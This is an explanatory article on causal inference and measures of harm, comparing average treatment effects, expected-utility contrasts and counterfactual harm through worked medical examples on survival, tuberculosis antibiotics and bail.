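# Average treatment effects and expected-utility comparisons as measures of harm

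## Potential outcomes, averages and defaults

An average treatment effect is the difference between the average outcome a group would have if everyone in it received a treatment and the average outcome it would have if no one did. Doctors, economists and technology companies estimate these effects from randomised experiments to decide whether a drug, a training scheme or a change to a website helps. Some statisticians would use the same quantity to define harm, so that an action is harmful when its expected outcome is lower than that of some default action. Critics reply that harm happens to individuals and may not show up in an average. The dispute matters in medicine, and also for software that recommends treatments or acts on people's behalf, because a program needs an explicit definition of harm before it can avoid causing it.

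### Two outcomes for every patient

The table shows how many years each of six imagined patients with the same disease would live after diagnosis, without a particular treatment and with it.

| Patient | Age | Years without treatment | Years with treatment | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | under 60 | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Bruno | under 60 | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Celia | under 60 | 6 | 7 | +1 |
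| Dov | 60 or over | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| Edith | 60 or over | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Frank | 60 or over | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| **Average** | | **3.5** | **4.5** | **+1** |

Each row gives a patient's two potential outcomes in years, written Y(0) for no treatment and Y(1) for treatment. Only one will occur, depending on what the doctor does. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in the 1920s for agricultural experiments, and Donald Rubin developed it into a general framework for cause and effect in the 1970s. The difference Y(1) − Y(0) is the individual effect, which is a gain of three years for Anna and a loss of two for Edith.

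The average treatment effect, or ATE, is the mean of the individual effects, here +1 year. It is also the difference between the two column averages, 4.5 − 3.5, because the average of a set of differences always equals the difference of the averages:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E stands for the mean over the population. The left-hand expression concerns rows and the right-hand one concerns columns, and much of the later argument turns on that.

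A conditional average effect is the average effect among people who share some recorded feature. Patients under 60 live an average of 4 years untreated and 6 treated, an effect of +2. Older patients average 3 years either way, so their conditional effect is zero, even though the treatment lengthens some of their lives and shortens the rest. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Path-specific harm decomposition* that comparing two means within any subgroup does not show whether a given member ends up worse off.

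### What a randomised trial measures

Nobody can fill in the whole table from observation. If Anna takes the treatment, her doctor can observe that she lives five years, but not that she would have lived two without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In one of his examples, a fourth-grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one, and a test at the end gives a score only for the programme the child took.

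Holland described two ways around the problem. The first is to assume that a thing behaves the same way each time. Scientists can sometimes do this, as we do when we flick a light switch on and off and conclude that it controls the light, but the assumption is hard to make about a patient who has died. The second way is statistical and uses the right-hand side of the equation above. Treated people provide information about the average of Y(1), and untreated people provide information about the average of Y(0), so nobody has to be in both groups.

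Suppose researchers pick three of the six patients at random for treatment and get Anna, Dov and Frank. They observe 5, 5 and 3 years in the treated group, and 4, 6 and 3 years for Bruno, Celia and Edith in the untreated group. Both groups average four years and four months, so the estimated effect is zero, although the true average effect is +1. The error is due to chance in a tiny sample. Across all twenty ways to choose three patients from six, the estimates average exactly +1. With thousands of patients, a single draw will usually give an estimate close to the true effect.

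The draw has to be random. A doctor who treated only the three younger patients would compare an average of 6 years with an average of 3 and report a gain three times too large. This error, which statisticians call confounding, arises because the younger patients would have lived longer anyway and also respond better to the treatment.

A large enough trial gives both column averages and shows how the outcomes in each column are spread out, such as how many treated patients live one year and how many live three. But it cannot show which treated and untreated outcomes belong to the same patient. Among the older patients, the untreated outcomes are 1, 3 and 5 years, and the treated outcomes are the same numbers in a different order, 5, 1 and 3. Suppose that in a second population Dov would live one year, Edith three and Frank five, with or without treatment. Each column would still contain the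 same numbers in each age group, but the treatment would have no effect on these three people, so Edith and Frank would lose nothing. Researchers could not distinguish the two populations with a trial of any size, even if they recorded everyone's age, although treatment takes two years of life from a third of the patients in the first population and from nobody in the second.

### Interventional and counterfactual quantities

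Wu and Wang (2026) base a general rule on this in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*. A quantity is interventional if it depends only on how outcomes would be distributed under each action taken separately, that is, on each column by itself. Examples are the average treatment effect, conditional average effects and the difference between the two columns' medians. A quantity is counterfactual if it also depends on how the columns pair up, or on the missing entry for a particular person. One example is the fraction harmed, which is the share of people with a negative individual effect. The two classes match the top two rungs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which rises from seeing to doing to imagining.

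Wu and Wang give an example with two groups of patients. In each group, 40% would survive without treatment and 60% with it, so the conditional average effect on survival is 20 percentage points. The treatment saves 20% of the patients and kills none in one group, but saves 50% and kills 30% in the other. A trial in either group would show the same two survival rates.

The border between the classes is partly a matter of convention. The average effect among people who took a treatment is interventional by Wu and Wang's rule but can count as counterfactual in Pearl's notation, and nobody disputes that a randomised trial can estimate it. Whether a trial can estimate a quantity is a separate question from how the quantity is classified. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if the distribution of the available data, together with the stated assumptions, leaves it only one possible value.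 *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that the average treatment effect is identified, but that for yes-or-no outcomes the fraction harmed is identified only in degenerate cases. For instance, if every untreated patient died, we would know that treatment had caused no deaths. Outside such cases, data from more patients would not identify the fraction harmed.

Some statisticians go further and say that the pairing may not exist. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, argue that the idea of each patient having two fixed outcomes before the doctor chooses makes sense only in a fully deterministic universe, and that even there nobody has the information to use them. A doctor can have only a probability of recovery under each option for patients with given features. On this view, the columns describe something real but the rows may not, so little would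 be lost because trials don't reveal the rows. Most of the literature on harm still uses potential outcomes, if only as a notation in which both sides can state their case.

### Utility and the default action

Some outcomes, such as years of life, are already numbers, but many are not. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) considers six possible results for a tuberculosis patient: death within a year, two grades of drug-resistant infection, latent infection, cure with side effects and cure without. Their order from worst to best is uncontroversial, but one cannot subtract a latent infection from a cure. A utility function solves this by giving each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes, so that differences and averages make sense. The order alone does not determine how large the differences are, so somebody has to judge, for example, how much worse death is than a resistant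 infection.

The expected utility of an action is the utility of each possible outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome under the action:

E[U | a] = Σ P(y | a) · U(a, y)

Here a is the action, y ranges over the outcomes, and P(y | a) is the chance of y if the doctor does a. If the doctor knows some features of the patient, the probabilities are those for people with the same features. Standard decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility. For a new patient who is equally likely to resemble any of the six in the table, and who cares only about years of life, the expected utilities are 3.5 without treatment and 4.5 with it. The expected-utility contrast is the second figure minus the first, which is the same as the average treatment effect. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) notes that the two are the same whenever utility is simply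 the outcome.

The expected-utility contrast differs from the average treatment effect when the patient cares about more than survival. U may depend on the action, so it can include cost, pain or months in hospital. A patient who finds the treatment as burdensome as losing a year and a half of life has an expected utility of 3.0 with treatment and 3.5 without it. The contrast is −0.5, while the average effect on survival is still +1.

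Ordinary utilities like these depend only on what was done and what happened. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, compare them with counterfactual utilities, which depend on both of a person's potential outcomes. Counterfactual utilities let a doctor count a death that the treatment caused as worse than a death that the treatment would have prevented. But their expected value generally depends on the joint distribution of the two potential outcomes, except for a special additive class.

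No treatment has been the chosen baseline for every comparison so far. Holland insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and the same is true of harm. Suppose an older drug would give each of the six patients two more years than no treatment would, raising their average to 5.5 years. The same new treatment then has an average effect of +1 year compared with no treatment and −1 year compared with the older drug.

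The default action is the action against which harm is measured. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the natural default for the harm a medicine does, and standard clinical practice as the default for medical negligence. People can sincerely disagree about which default to use. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares outcomes with a default level of utility instead of a default action. It describes a patient who dies because a hospital's automated system overlooked an operable tumour. A human would probably have caught it, but the system is more accurate than humans overall. The family compares the death with what would have happened with a human diagnosis, while the hospital compares it only with what could have happened under its policy of using the system. Under the paper's definition, the two sides disagree about the choice of default. Beckers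 and colleagues consider this a merit of the definition, and they treat disagreement over euthanasia in the same way.

### Being worse off than otherwise

In everyday speech, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account of harm, and *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* (Carlson, 2018) describes it as probably the most widely held account. It concerns harm on balance, so somebody who breaks a man's leg while saving his life has probably benefited him overall. If the default is no treatment, the account implies that treating all six patients in the table harms Edith and Frank and benefits the other four.

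The account has well-known difficulties. In one example, a man punches someone who would otherwise have taken a worse blow from a baseball bat. The account implies that the punch was a benefit, which many people find plainly false. Richens and colleagues think a careful causal analysis can deal with such cases, and they build their own measure on the account.

Carlson's main objection is that harms and benefits, as the account defines them, can fail to match a person's reasons for acting. Suppose a player wins $1,000 for hitting one dartboard, $1,200 for hitting a thin ring around it and $100 for hitting a second board. If a dart that hits the first board would otherwise have hit the ring, the hit harms the player. If a dart that hits the second board would otherwise have hit nothing, the hit benefits the player. Yet the player has no reason to prefer the second board. The mismatch arises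 because each throw is compared with a different alternative. If both are compared with one fixed default, such as not throwing, the first board is worth $1,000 and the second $100, so the first ranks higher, as it should. This is a practical argument for naming a default action at the outset, though Carlson tentatively doubts that stating an alternative saves the account as a philosophical theory of harm.

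The philosopher Adam Wingårdh raises a newer objection in an abstract that appears in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He argues that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off otherwise nor true that they would not have been. Dawid and Senn have a similar doubt about the rows of the table, though they come to it from statistics.

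Both disputed measures are meant to capture the everyday idea of harm. Counterfactual harm applies that idea to each row, so it counts two people in the table as harmed and depends on information that trials do not supply. Interventionist harm, a term used in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023), applies it to expected utility given what is known about the patient. If utility is years of life and the doctor knows only the patient's age, the table shows no harm by this measure, since the effects conditional on age are +2 and 0. This measure needs only averages taken down the columns, which a trial can estimate. The dispute is over whether a difference between two averages can measure harm.

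## Harm as a fall in expected outcome below a default

Write d for the default action and x for the features known about a person. An action a does interventionist harm to that person when

E[U | a, x] < E[U | d, x]

An action harms people with features x if they do worse on average under the action than under the default. The expected-utility contrast for them is then negative, and its absolute value is the size of the harm. If the contrast is zero or positive, the action does no harm.

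This definition differs from ordinary talk about harm in two ways. The formula includes nothing that happens after the doctor acts, so the verdict does not depend on how the patient fares. The verdict is also the same for every patient with the same known features. Suppose that 30% of patients with certain known features recover without a drug and 20% recover with it. By this definition, a doctor who gives the drug to ten of them harms all ten, including those who recover. If the percentages were reversed, the doctor would harm none of them, even if the drug killed someone who would otherwise have recovered.

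For Sarvet and Stensrud, the default is no treatment, and x stands for the patient's *relevant features*. These are the largest set of measured pre-treatment features for which the investigator can treat as known whether the average effect is positive or negative. A doctor may have a patient's whole genome on file, but if trials have reported results only by age and sex, and nobody has other grounds for a judgement, only age and sex are relevant.

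There may be more than one largest set. Suppose trials have shown that a drug helps women on average and hurts people over 70 on average, but nobody has studied women over 70 separately. For a woman of 75, "female" and "over 70" are sets of the same size that lead to opposite conclusions, and the definition doesn't specify which to use. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem.

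Sawant and Stensrud adapt the definition to cases with several treatments. They compare each new treatment with the standard of care and leave out the features, so the verdict applies to a population. A new treatment does interventionist harm if its expected utility is below that of standard care. In the same setting, they say counterfactual harm exists if there is any chance that a patient would be worse off with the new treatment. By that test almost every drug is harmful, because somebody will react badly to it. A drug passes the interventionist test much more easily, because it counts as harmful only if its losses outweigh its gains.

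### The argument from due care

Sarvet and Stensrud's case for the definition comes from medical ethics. They start with the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, in which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress equate the duty of non-maleficence with "first, do no harm" and hold that it forbids doctors to impose risks of harm as well as to inflict harm. When the outcome is uncertain, a doctor breaches the duty by falling short of a standard of due care. Several treatments for one disease can meet that standard, because the profession accepts a new treatment once it is judged no worse than the old one, often on the basis of trials that compare averages.

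Suppose 90% of patients would survive with either of two drugs, 5% only with the old one, and 5% only with the new one. A doctor who prescribes the new drug meets the standard of care, although 5% of patients die who would have lived on the old drug. Sarvet and Stensrud argue that if meeting the standard of care is the same as upholding non-maleficence, and non-maleficence is the same as doing no harm, then this doctor has done no harm, so "harm" in the maxim cannot mean counterfactual harm.

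The weak point is the inference from due care to the absence of harm. A doctor who takes due care has done what a doctor should and has wronged nobody, but a patient may still have been harmed. If a patient dies of an allergic reaction that no one could have foreseen, most people would say that the drug harmed the patient and that the doctor was not at fault. Negligence law also separates fault from harm, since a patient who sues must prove both that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. Queensborough Community College's *The Moral Climate of Health Care*, a text for students of medical ethics, explains due care as a limit to acceptable risks, which leaves some risk of injury. Even the phrase "risk of harm" is hard to understand on the interventionist definition, because it refers to a bad event that may or may not follow, whereas interventionist harm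 has already occurred once the doctor chooses the worse option.

Sarvet and Stensrud also discuss the "but for" test in American malpractice law, under which a doctor is liable only if the patient would have escaped the bad outcome without the doctor's action. They argue that if courts demanded certainty, this seemingly counterfactual test would amount to two facts about averages, namely that all such patients do well without the treatment and all do badly with it. But civil courts usually ask only whether the doctor's action more likely than not caused the injury, and the equivalence does not hold under that lower standard.

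The due-care argument can also be used against the definition it supports. Researchers usually call a new treatment "non-inferior" if it is worse than the old one by no more than a margin fixed in advance. If 90% of patients survive on the old drug and the margin is two percentage points, a new drug with 89% survival can pass, and a doctor who prescribes it then meets the standard of care. But if the old drug is the default and the new one has no other advantage to make up for the lost percentage point, the new drug does interventionist harm. So if due care ruled out harm, the definition would be wrong to count this case as harm.

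The premise that trials set the standard is only partly true of the law, though the law is moving towards it. According to *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), published in JAMA, American law traditionally relied on customary practice, meaning what doctors usually do, whether or not a trial supports it. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars, approved a restatement of malpractice law based on reasonable care. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* says that custom informs the new standard but does not determine it, and Practical Neurology's *Updated Medical Malpractice Legal Standards Detailed in New Report* (2025) reports a shift towards evidence-based medicine. Courts do not have to follow such restatements, but they may.

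The maxim "first, do no harm" may have too little content to support either definition. *The Application Matters* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, notes that the phrase is not in the Hippocratic Oath and seems to go back to Thomas Sydenham, a seventeenth-century English physician. An older Hippocratic text tells doctors to help, or at least to do no harm. The American physician Louis Lasagna objected that a doctor who took the maxim literally would have to withhold every important therapy, since only inert remedies are sure to hurt nobody. He wanted doctors to balance possible gains against possible harms, which is roughly what an expected-utility contrast does. *The Application Matters* concludes instead that the maxim expresses a commitment to respect each patient, rather than a rule for optimising decisions.

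Sarvet and Stensrud say that they promote neither approach. Their argument works better as a claim about conduct. A doctor who avoids interventionist harm has made a choice at least as good as the default, given what anyone could know, but this doesn't settle whether the patient was harmed.

### From a trial to a verdict

The practical case for the definition is that a randomised trial can supply both sides of the inequality. Dawid and Senn analyse an invented example in which 49% of men with a disease would recover if all of them took a drug, and 21% if none did. Let recovery have a utility of 1 and failure to recover a utility of 0. A doctor with a new patient needs to know the chance of recovery with the drug for men like him. Sarvet and Stensrud's appendix derives it from trial data in four steps:

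1. The patient's chance of recovery with the drug is the same as the chance for similar men at the time of the trial. This assumes that the disease, the drug and the rest of medical care have not changed in ways that matter.
2. The chance for similar men is the same as the chance for similar men who joined the trial. This assumes that, among men with the same features, those who join trials would do no better or worse than those who don't.
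3. The chance for men in the trial is the same as the chance for those who received the drug, because a random draw decided who would get it.
4. For men who received the drug, the outcome with the drug is the one that the researchers observed. This assumes that getting the drug in the trial is equivalent to getting it from the doctor.

In symbols, with Y(a) for the outcome under action a,

E[Y(a) | x] now = E[Y(a) | x] then = E[Y(a) | x, in trial] = E[Y(a) | x, in trial, received a] = E[Y | x, in trial, received a]

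The last expression is an average calculated from the trial's records, here 0.49. The same steps for the men who did not get the drug give 0.21. The contrast is +0.28, so the drug does no interventionist harm compared with no treatment. If there are more than two outcomes, researchers can estimate the probability of each one in this way and weight it by that outcome's utility.

Randomisation guarantees only the third step. Dawid and Senn find it highly implausible that trial participants resemble the patients doctors will later treat, since entry criteria exclude many people. They cite the TARGET study of osteoarthritis drugs, which compared lumiracoxib with naproxen at some centres and with ibuprofen at others. The two halves of the study had nearly identical designs, but their patients differed in important ways at the start, and outcomes differed even among patients on lumiracoxib.

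Dawid and Senn answer that a comparison between treatments may carry over to other patients even if the average outcome under each treatment does not. For instance, drug companies test whether two formulations of a drug are equivalent by giving both to healthy young volunteers. Frail elderly patients will have quite different drug concentrations in their blood, but researchers expect the ratio of concentrations between the two formulations to be about the same. On Dawid and Senn's account, deciding whether to treat requires only that the sign of the average effect carry over.

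If recovery is all that matters, the sign of the treatment's effect is enough to determine whether the treatment is harmful. If the treatment also has a downside, the size of the effect matters too. Suppose a man would accept a loss of up to 20 percentage points in his chance of recovery to avoid the drug's side effects. He is better off with the drug if it adds 28 points to that chance, and worse off if it adds 10. Sarvet and Stensrud's definition of relevant features has the same problem, because it requires investigators to know only the sign of the effect on the outcome, while whether the treatment is harmful depends on utility.

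Researchers who use records of ordinary treatment, where doctors and patients made their own choices, need two further conditions in place of the random draw. First, the records must include enough features that treated and untreated people who share them are comparable. Dawid and Senn call such a set of features a sufficient covariate. Second, every combination of features must include both treated and untreated people. This condition is called positivity.

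In a larger population with the same averages as the six patients in the first table, younger patients live 4 years untreated and 6 treated, and older patients live 3 years either way. A doctor sees 100 of each and treats 80 of the younger patients and 20 of the older ones, choosing within each age group without regard to anything that affects survival. The treated patients live 5.4 years on average and the untreated ones 3.2, a difference of 2.2 years. The difference is 2 years among younger patients and zero among older ones. Since the groups are equal in size, the average treatment effect is 1 year, less than half the raw difference. If the doctor had treated no older patients, positivity would fail and the records would contain nothing about how older patients fare with treatment. Researchers can easily check positivity, but they can't prove from any number of records that age was the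 only factor they had to account for.

### The utility scale

Even after a perfect trial, three choices remain, and each can reverse the verdict on whether a treatment is harmful. One is which utility scale to use for the outcomes. In Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example, patients have a latent infection that may become active, and they can take strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics or nothing. The table gives the probability of each of the six outcomes and two utility scales that rank them in the same order.

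| Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Infection resistant to strong antibiotics | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Infection resistant to weak antibiotics | 0 | 0 | 5/6 | 4 | 5 |
| Latent infection | 5/6 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Cure with side effects | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Cure without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 10 | 10 |
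| **Expected utility, first scale** | **25/6** | **36/6** | **30/6** | | |
| **Expected utility, second scale** | **40/6** | **30/6** | **35/6** | | |

On the first scale, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst. On the second, the order is reversed, so both antibiotics do interventionist harm compared with no treatment. Most of the change comes from latent infection, which is worth 5 on the first scale and 8 on the second, where it is almost as good as a cure. A third scale numbers the outcomes from 1 to 6 and gives all three options an expected utility of 3.5, so neither antibiotic does harm or good. Sawant and Stensrud add that a suitable scale can produce any order of the three options. With a fixed scale, however, the ranking is consistent, whereas they show that pairwise rankings by counterfactual harm can form a cycle.

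The scale would not matter if one option gave patients at least as good a chance as the others of reaching every level of health. Here the strong antibiotics prevent all deaths within the year, but they leave only half of patients with a latent infection or better, compared with five-sixths under no treatment. Somebody has to decide how to weigh these outcomes. Counting only deaths is one such decision, because it gives a drug-resistant infection the same value as a cure. On that scale both antibiotics are equally good and no treatment is the worst option.

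When there are only two outcomes and utility depends on nothing else, any scale that ranks recovery above non-recovery leads to the same verdict, as Dawid and Senn note. The verdict can change if utility also depends on the action. Koch and colleagues describe a judge who must either release a defendant before trial or impose cash bail. In their invented figures, 5/6 of defendants would avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 would avoid it with bail. If release is the default and only rearrest counts, bail has a contrast of 6/7 − 5/6 = 1/42 and does no harm. If the judge also subtracts c for the burden bail places on a defendant, on a scale where avoiding one rearrest is worth 1, the contrast becomes 1/42 − c, and bail is harmful when c is more than about 0.024.

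Health economists often measure utility in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. This gives everyone a common scale, but patients value health differently. If utility is measured by each patient's own values, the same antibiotic could harm one person with latent tuberculosis and benefit another with an identical medical record. A regulator who approves a drug for both has to use one scale, and the resulting judgment about harm or benefit may be wrong for one of them by that person's own standards.

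### The default

On the first tuberculosis scale, a doctor who prescribes weak antibiotics does no harm if the default is no treatment, but does harm if strong antibiotics are the standard of care. The definitions in the two papers that Stensrud co-wrote would therefore classify the same prescription differently.

The choice of default also determines whether doctors can do harm by omission. Nobody can do interventionist harm by taking the default action, because the contrast between the default and itself is always zero. If no treatment is the default, a doctor who sends a tuberculosis patient home without drugs has done no harm, however good the available drugs are. If strong antibiotics are the default, the same decision lowers the patient's expected outcome by 11/6 of a point and is the most harmful of the three options. Neither default is neutral, since the first fits the idea that harming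 someone requires doing something to them, and the second fits the expectation that doctors will provide the care patients would normally get.

A default can also be an existing policy under which different people do different things. In Dawid and Senn's example, 70% of the men choose the drug when left to themselves and 30% decline it. In each group, 70% recover, so the overall recovery rate is 70%. The men are improbably good at choosing, since those who want the drug would never recover without it and those who decline it would never recover with it. Recovery would therefore be 49% if everyone took the drug and 21% if no one did. If a health authority made the drug compulsory, recovery would be 28 percentage points higher than with no treatment, but 21 points lower than if the men decided for themselves. Compulsion therefore does interventionist harm when the default is letting the men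 decide.

Sarvet and Stensrud's notation allows such comparisons, since it includes the average outcome under any rule for assigning treatment. Existing practice is the easiest rule to evaluate because its average outcome is already in the records, so no randomisation is needed. But the men in those records have to be comparable with the men in the trial.

### The features

For Edith in the first section's table, the relevant effect is a gain of one year if her doctor knows nothing about her, and zero if the doctor knows that she is over 60. Suppose a blood test shows that Edith and Frank have weak kidneys and that Dov, the third older patient, does not. Older patients with weak kidneys live four years untreated and two treated, so the effect for Edith is a loss of two years. The treatment harms her only if the doctor takes her kidneys into account.

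The feature can be non-medical, such as a person's own choice about treatment. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) take each man's choice into account in Dawid and Senn's example and show that compulsory treatment helps the men on average but harms those who would have declined the drug.

If Edith has not had the blood test, guessing the result doesn't help. There is a one-in-three chance that she is like Dov, who gains four years, and a two-in-three chance that she is like the patients who lose two. The expected effect is 4/3 − 4/3 = 0, the same as the average for older patients. Dawid and Senn argue generally that a doctor who doesn't know some feature of a patient should use the average effect across that feature's possible values, weighted by their probability.

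This is sensible advice for making a decision, but it has odd results as an account of harm. Suppose doctors routinely test older patients' kidneys, but no trial has reported results by kidney function and nobody has other evidence of how it affects the outcome. Kidney function is not a relevant feature, so treating Edith does her no interventionist harm. Once a trial reports the loss of two years, treating an identical patient does cause interventionist harm. Most people would say the trial had revealed a harm that was already happening to patients like Edith. One could avoid this by using every measured feature, whether or not anyone knows its effect. Harm would then not depend on the state of research, but doctors often couldn't tell whether they were causing it.

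Sarvet and Stensrud's definition also has a problem because it counts only features that someone has measured. A doctor who skips a cheap blood test that due care would normally require can therefore treat Edith without doing her interventionist harm, while a doctor who runs the test and then makes the same decision does harm her. The definition would count the careless doctor's treatment as harmful only if x included the features that a competent doctor would have measured, but judging harm would then first require a standard of negligence.

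## How gains to some cancel losses to others

Even if everyone agrees on the default, the utility scale and the relevant features, the expected-utility contrast gives only the difference between total gains and total losses, not the size of either. In the table of six patients, Anna, Bruno, Celia and Dov gain ten years between them, while Edith and Frank lose four. The net gain is six years, so the average effect is one year per person.

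### Benefit minus harm

Richens and colleagues prove that every expected-utility contrast breaks down in this way. Let D be a person's individual effect, measured in utility. Split D into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

benefit = max(D, 0)

harm = max(−D, 0)

Anna's benefit is 3 and her harm is 0, while Edith's benefit is 0 and her harm is 2. The proof takes three steps:

1. For every person, D = benefit − harm. If D is positive or zero, the harm is zero and the benefit is D. If D is negative, the benefit is zero and the harm is −D, so benefit minus harm is again D.
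2. Averaging both sides over everyone gives E[D] = E[benefit] − E[harm].
3. By the same averaging, E[D] is also the expected-utility contrast.

Steps 2 and 3 give two expressions for E[D], which must be equal. For people with features x,

E[U | a, x] − E[U | d, x] = E[benefit | x] − E[harm | x]

For the six patients, the right-hand side is 10/6 − 4/6 = 1.

In the second population from the first section, where the treatment has no effect on the older patients, the right-hand side is 6/6 − 0 = 1. Benefit and harm are both 4/6 of a year smaller, so the average effect is the same.

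More generally, suppose one action has expected benefit B and expected harm H, and another has K more of each. The second action's contrast is (B + K) − (H + K) = B − H, the same as the first's, and K can be as large as the range of outcomes allows. Richens and colleagues conclude that anyone who maximises expected utility is indifferent to harm, meaning that they will accept any amount of extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit.

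If the outcome is simply recovery or no recovery, everyone who gains or loses does so by exactly 1. Expected benefit is then the share of people who benefit, expected harm is the fraction harmed, and

ATE = P(benefit) − P(harm)

Even Dawid and Senn, who doubt that the pairing of outcomes exists, derive this formula. *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) applies it to an invented drug that Dawid and Senn also discuss. The drug benefits 49% of men and harms 21%, for an average effect of 28 percentage points. It benefits 27.9% of women and harms none, for an average effect of 27.9 points. A doctor who compared the two averages would think the drug worked equally well for both sexes. The exact percentages for men come from combining the trial with records of how patients fare when they choose for themselves whether to take the drug. From the trial alone, Dawid and Senn can conclude only that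 the drug harms between 0 and 21% of men.

*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) uses the same formula to present Pearl and Scott Mueller's proposal that doctors consider the two probabilities as well as the difference between them.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate the problem with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. The table shows the outcomes for 100 patients under each treatment, grouped by whether they would have survived untreated.

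| Without treatment | With treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | Survives | 50 | 40 |
| Survives | Dies (harm) | 0 | 10 |
| Dies | Survives (benefit) | 30 | 40 |
| Dies | Dies | 20 | 10 |
| **Total survivors** | | **80** | **80** |

Both treatments raise survival from 50% to 80%, an average effect of 0.3. Of every 100 patients, 50 would die without treatment. Treatment 1 saves 30 of them and makes nobody worse off, so its effect is 0.3 − 0. Treatment 2 saves 40 of them but kills 10 patients who would have survived, so its effect is 0.4 − 0.1. The second treatment has 0.1 more of both benefit and harm, so K is 0.1 and cancels out of the average effect. Richens and colleagues assert that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. Doctors could not base that preference on survival rates, because the rates are the same for both treatments.

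The allergic reaction kills 20 patients. Under a comparison with no treatment, only 10 of them count as harmed, because the other 10 would have died of the disease anyway. Many people would say that the treatment killed all 20.

The figure of 10 also depends on an assumption. Richens and colleagues treat the allergy as independent of whether a patient would have survived untreated, so 20% of the would-be survivors have it, and treatment 2 harms 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of all patients. If only patients who would have died untreated had the allergy, treatment 2 would harm nobody and its contrast would be 0.3 − 0, as it is for treatment 1. If only would-be survivors had it, the contrast would be 0.5 − 0.2. In all three cases, the survival rates would be 50% without treatment and 80% with treatment 2.

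Independence is a strong assumption about real patients. *Shall we count the living or the dead*, a LessWrong post about a related model, drew the objection that allergic reactions are not independent. Its author agreed that the assumption fails in many realistic cases, but replied that a small correlation would make little difference. It would make little difference here either. If 22% of would-be survivors and 18% of the others had the allergy, treatment 2 would harm 11 patients in 100 instead of 10.

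For treatment 1, the independence assumption affects the survival rate but not the harm. The treatment cannot make anyone worse off, because the patients it fails to cure fare as they would have without it. The survival rate is 80% only if half of the 40 uncured patients would have survived anyway, which again assumes that the cure is equally likely to work in patients who would have survived untreated and in those who would have died.

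Treatment 1 is harmless compared with no treatment, but not compared with treatment 2. Suppose treatment 2 is standard care and therefore the default. Assume, as in the original model, that patients' resistance to treatment 1, allergy to treatment 2 and natural robustness are all independent. Then 20% of patients die on treatment 1, and 80% of these would have survived on treatment 2, so switching to treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. It also benefits 16%, because 20% are allergic to treatment 2 and 80% of these survive on treatment 1. The contrast is 0.16 − 0.16 = 0.

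### Unequal sizes and zero averages

Gains and losses can cancel even if the amounts per person are very different. Suppose that an action gives 990 people out of 1,000 1 unit each and takes 90 units from each of the other ten. The gains add up to 990 and the losses to 900, so the average effect is +0.09 and the action does no interventionist harm. If a unit is a week of healthy life, ten people lose about 21 months each and the others gain a week each.

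If 990 people gain 1 unit each and ten people lose, the action counts as harmful on average only when the ten lose more than 99 units each. An action would also count as harmless if ten people gained 100 units each and 990 lost 1 unit each, because the average effect would be +0.01 units, even though 99% of people would be worse off.

Neither part of the identity shows how a total is spread over individuals. Expected harm is 0.9 units whether ten people in 1,000 lose 90 units each or 900 lose one unit each. The fraction harmed distinguishes these cases, at 1% and 90%, but it would still be 1% if the ten people lost only one unit each.

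An action can have an average effect of zero and still leave some people worse off. Kallus considers a population in which a quarter of people do well under either option, a quarter do badly under either, a quarter do well only with the action and a quarter do well only with the default. The third group's gains cancel the fourth group's losses, so the average effect is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 and the action does no interventionist harm, even though it leaves a quarter of people worse off. Kallus objects that a change with zero average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless.'"

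The same thing can happen when a company tests a new version of a website. If half of the users shown each version click, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have persuaded half of users to start clicking and caused the other half to stop. Kallus points out that effects on individuals can have consequences for the company's reputation and operations, so the difference can matter even to a manager who cares only about the business.

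In the website test, it is possible that nobody lost anything, but some patients must lose in Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example, even on the scale of 1 to 6 that makes strong antibiotics and no treatment equally good. Half of the patients who take the antibiotics get a resistant infection, worth 2. Without treatment, only one in six would have died, and the rest would have had a latent infection, worth 4. So even if everyone who would have died is among those with a resistant infection, at least 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 of all patients have a resistant infection instead of a latent one. Sawant and Stensrud accept that patients face some chance of counterfactual harm here, but stress that nobody can know before prescribing which patients will suffer it.

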